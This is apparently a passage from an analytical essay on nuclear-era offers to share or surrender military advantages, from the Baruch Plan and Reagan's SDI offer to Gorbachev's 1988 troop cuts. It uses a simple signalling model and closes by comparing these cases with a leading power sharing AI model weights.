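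Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening. Each government would then have six months to pass laws against violations, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would work out how to police the ban. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to trust that no Soviet laboratory was secretly building one.

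| Proposal | What the United States would have given up | When | What it would have kept meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Further bomb-making, and free use of its existing bombs | Once the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same | Impounded bombs, plants and know-how |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Scientific knowledge first, then plants and stockpiles, with bomb design last | In stages over several years | Its bombs, and the freedom to make more until a date that governments had yet to agree |
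| Baruch, June 1946 | The same, with no veto for violators | Bombs and full know-how only after controls and punishments were working | Bombs, bomb-making and know-how |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All its bombs, and the right to make more | Within three months | Know-how, and a lead in experience |

### How Moscow read the offer

In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. The plan's terms gave him good grounds for saying so. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in it. The plan's international Authority would begin with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then abandon the process, keeping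 its bombs and knowing more about Soviet resources.

Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same complaint. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking the Soviets to give up both before it decided whether to commit itself. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

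In the example used so far, a transfer has to lower the leader's chance of dominance from 0.6 to 0.24 or below to expose a dominance-seeker. The early stages of the Baruch Plan would have left that chance about the same or raised it. The last stages would have denied a dominance-seeker nearly everything it wanted, because no country would then have owned bombs or the plants to make them. But a leader that agrees to give something up in stages reveals its aims only if stopping early would hurt it, and the United States could have stopped early with its advantage intact.

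A frightened leader that sought only security might have proposed the same plan. According to OSTI, Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because American troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Moscow therefore could not tell from the plan which kind of leader it faced.

Soviet diplomacy gave Washington no better evidence. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before any of these offers. In November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international control, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on cables from his papers, cautions against inferring that he or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In December, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto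 in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Historians disagree about whether an earlier or more generous offer would have fared better. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control before anyone had a weapon. Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that by choosing secrecy, Roosevelt gave up a possible route to postwar control without testing it. Telling Stalin in 1944 would have conceded fairly little, however. His spies had already told him about the project, and American officials had known of Soviet atomic spying since 1943.

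Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined". Stalin did not appear to fear an arms race, opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil and treated scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better American policy would have changed the result, though they mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had told him about the American one. Gromyko had said much the same forty years after the American offer, adding that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

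The sceptics have the better evidence about Stalin, though no American offer began with sharing the bombs themselves. If he would have built a bomb whatever Washington gave him, sharing would not have reduced opposition to the United States, and even a state that sought only security had little reason to share.

The American lead was a complete monopoly, but nobody knew how long it would last. In 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. One later war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States could not have taken back any knowledge it shared, but it could have kept its bombs and plants for most of the transition.

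Officials also disagreed about how useful the monopoly was. Some called the bomb "the winning weapon", but Byrnes softened his position after finding that it did not help him negotiate with Moscow. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and poor intelligence about where to drop them.

Reagan later cited these years as evidence of American good intentions. In 1986 he told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its nuclear weapons when nobody else had any, and that it could have dictated to the whole world but had not. The United States had 13 bombs and a war-weary public, though, so even a government that wanted to dictate to the world might have held back.

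### A promise to share what did not yet exist

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons, some based in space, that would shoot down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and use such a shield to stop whatever missiles survived. A shield that effective would have given the United States a decisive advantage. Reagan offered to share it, and had said so in public by 1984, when he debated his election opponent Walter Mondale.

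Reagan repeated the offer at his summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. On the first afternoon he said he was ready to sign a treaty committing the United States to "share the benefits of strategic defense", according to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). The treaty would take effect together with the elimination of ballistic missiles. The word "benefits" left unclear whether the Soviet Union would receive the designs, a finished system or only American protection.

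Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously, because the United States would not share oil equipment, automated machine tools or even dairy machinery. He said that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought the United States would keep the benefits to itself.

The next day Reagan again said he would make the defences available if the Soviet side wanted them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He finally proposed that both countries stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years. They would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. After that, either could deploy defences. Gorbachev also wanted to eliminate bombers and to confine testing of space-based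 defences to laboratories for the ten years. Reagan rejected the laboratory limit, and the summit ended without an agreement.

A dominance-seeker gives up nothing when it promises to share a technology after the research succeeds. If the research fails, it has nothing to share, and if the research succeeds, it can decide whether to keep its word once it has the advantage. Suppose that, in the example, such a promise would persuade the rival to stand aside. A dominance-seeker then expects 60 if it escapes the promise, 16 if it has to share and 20 if it refuses to promise. It will promise unless the chance of being forced to share is above about 91%. A security-seeker would promise too, since the most it can lose is 4. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise and has no good reason to stand aside.

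In Reagan's case that chance was probably much lower. On his own timetable, neither country would have deployed a shield until nearly eight years after he left office, so the decision to share it would have fallen to a later president, whom he could not bind. Signing a treaty might have raised the chance somewhat, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either country withdraw with six months' notice. Reagan may have been sincere, but Gorbachev had no way to verify that.

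Gorbachev's point about dairy machinery was sensible, since a government that withholds ordinary equipment seems unlikely to hand over its most advanced weapons later. But export restrictions show only how willing a government is to share, and a security-seeker may impose them too. China would have a similar reason to doubt an American promise to share advanced AI later, because Washington restricts the chips that China can buy today.

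Reagan's timetable offered firmer reassurance than his promise. If both countries destroyed their ballistic missiles before either deployed a shield, neither could launch a first strike with them and then rely on the shield to block retaliation. But Gorbachev worried that one side might keep weapons under the guise of defence, and Reagan wanted a shield in case somebody built missiles again.

The United States did not yet have the lead that Reagan offered to share. He told Gorbachev that it had no defence against a nuclear attack, while the Soviet Union had one around Moscow. The American advantage was a research programme that might not succeed. Yet both men considered it so important that they gave up the chance to eliminate their ballistic missiles because they could not agree on where researchers could test the shield. Reagan's refusal to give way on testing showed how much he valued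 the shield, but not whether he wanted it for protection or dominance.

### What Gorbachev gave up in 1987 and 1988

Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev had told his colleagues to take American security interests into account, according to Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive. Washington could not read them at the time, so Gorbachev had to persuade it through his actions. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* treats Gorbachev's concessions over the next few years as a successful case of reassurance.

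At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused to settle anything unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. In December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, under inspection by each other's officials. Gorbachev also let Britain and France keep their nuclear missiles, a concession he had already offered at Reykjavik.

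Moscow lost less under the treaty than one would guess from the numbers. The Soviet Union could still hit any target in Western Europe with its long-range missiles, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Even a hostile Soviet government might have accepted that exchange.

Gorbachev's next step was harder to explain as a bargain, because he asked for nothing in return. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also pull out assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly for attacking. In all, it would remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe.

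The Soviet lead in this case was in conventional forces. That autumn, NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had about 16,400. Western planners feared that the Pact could use this advantage to overrun West Germany or intimidate its neighbours. The advantage was probably less useful than it looked, because an invasion might have led to nuclear war. The cuts left the Warsaw Pact well ahead in tanks but made a surprise attack much harder. Moscow could have rebuilt the divisions, but that would have taken time and NATO would have noticed.

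Western leaders changed their minds at different times. In Moscow in May 1988, a few months after signing the INF Treaty, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. In November, Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said the Cold War was over. But in January 1989, after the UN speech, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said it was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy towards Moscow. Its doubts largely faded only after the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989.

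This pattern fits Kydd's theory fairly well. The sceptics had a reasonable case as long as Moscow kept most of its army in place, because a hostile government might also have cut its forces to save money while it repaired its economy. That explanation became much harder to believe once Moscow gave up Eastern Europe, the territory from which it could have attacked the West. This was also very hard to reverse, since Moscow would have had to reconquer the region.

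But Western governments may have relaxed partly because the Soviet Union was becoming weaker, whatever its leaders wanted. Troop cuts both reveal intentions and reduce the capacity to attack, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. The cuts are also less clear evidence of Soviet intentions if Moscow could not have afforded its army for much longer, because it then gave up less than it seemed to.

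Gorbachev's concessions also differed from the two American offers because he destroyed or withdrew his own weapons rather than offering to share technology. The West gained relative strength, but no technology that it could use against him or pass on to others.

### What the two offers cannot show

The American offers are poor evidence of what a completed transfer would do. The Soviet Union responded to words and draft treaties, and might have responded differently to designs or working equipment. The offers also can't show how much a transfer would have harmed the United States, because the Soviet Union never had a chance to misuse one.

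The Baruch Plan does not prove that Washington was willing to share atomic technology, because a leading power can safely make a generous offer if it expects its rival to refuse. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had lost hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They also cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start.

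The United States came closest to an actual transfer unintentionally, when its government published the Smyth Report, an account of how American scientists had developed the bomb, in August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, supported publication partly to justify the project's cost, and did not expect the report to be of much use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it proved especially helpful to the Soviet programme. The US government had not meant the report as reassurance, and the following year Molotov was still accusing the United States of guarding a monopoly.

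Even with that report and the help of spies, the Soviet Union needed four years and a vast industrial effort to build a bomb. One historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. It could not get uranium plants or a stockpile of bomb material from a document. With missile defence, too, the Soviet Union would still have had to build and deploy whatever the designs described. A leader could therefore share theory first and hold back the equipment until later.

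AI model weights are much easier to copy. A rival with enough suitable chips could start running the leader's model as soon as it received the file. The leader would have no long period of construction in which to change its mind, unless it offered only access it could withdraw. A leader that shares its weights also keeps its own copy, whereas the United States would have had fewer bombs if it had given its bombs to an international authority. The leader's advantage falls only because the rival becomes stronger. The leader could also offer to delete its own copy, but it would be very hard to prove that it had not kept another.

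Another difference, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's advantage once its enemy can reliably strike back, while there is no obvious level at which better AI would stop being useful. Once the Soviet Union had a secure arsenal, the United States could do little to regain its old advantage by building more bombs, but a leader that hands over an AI model can regain its advantage by training a better one.
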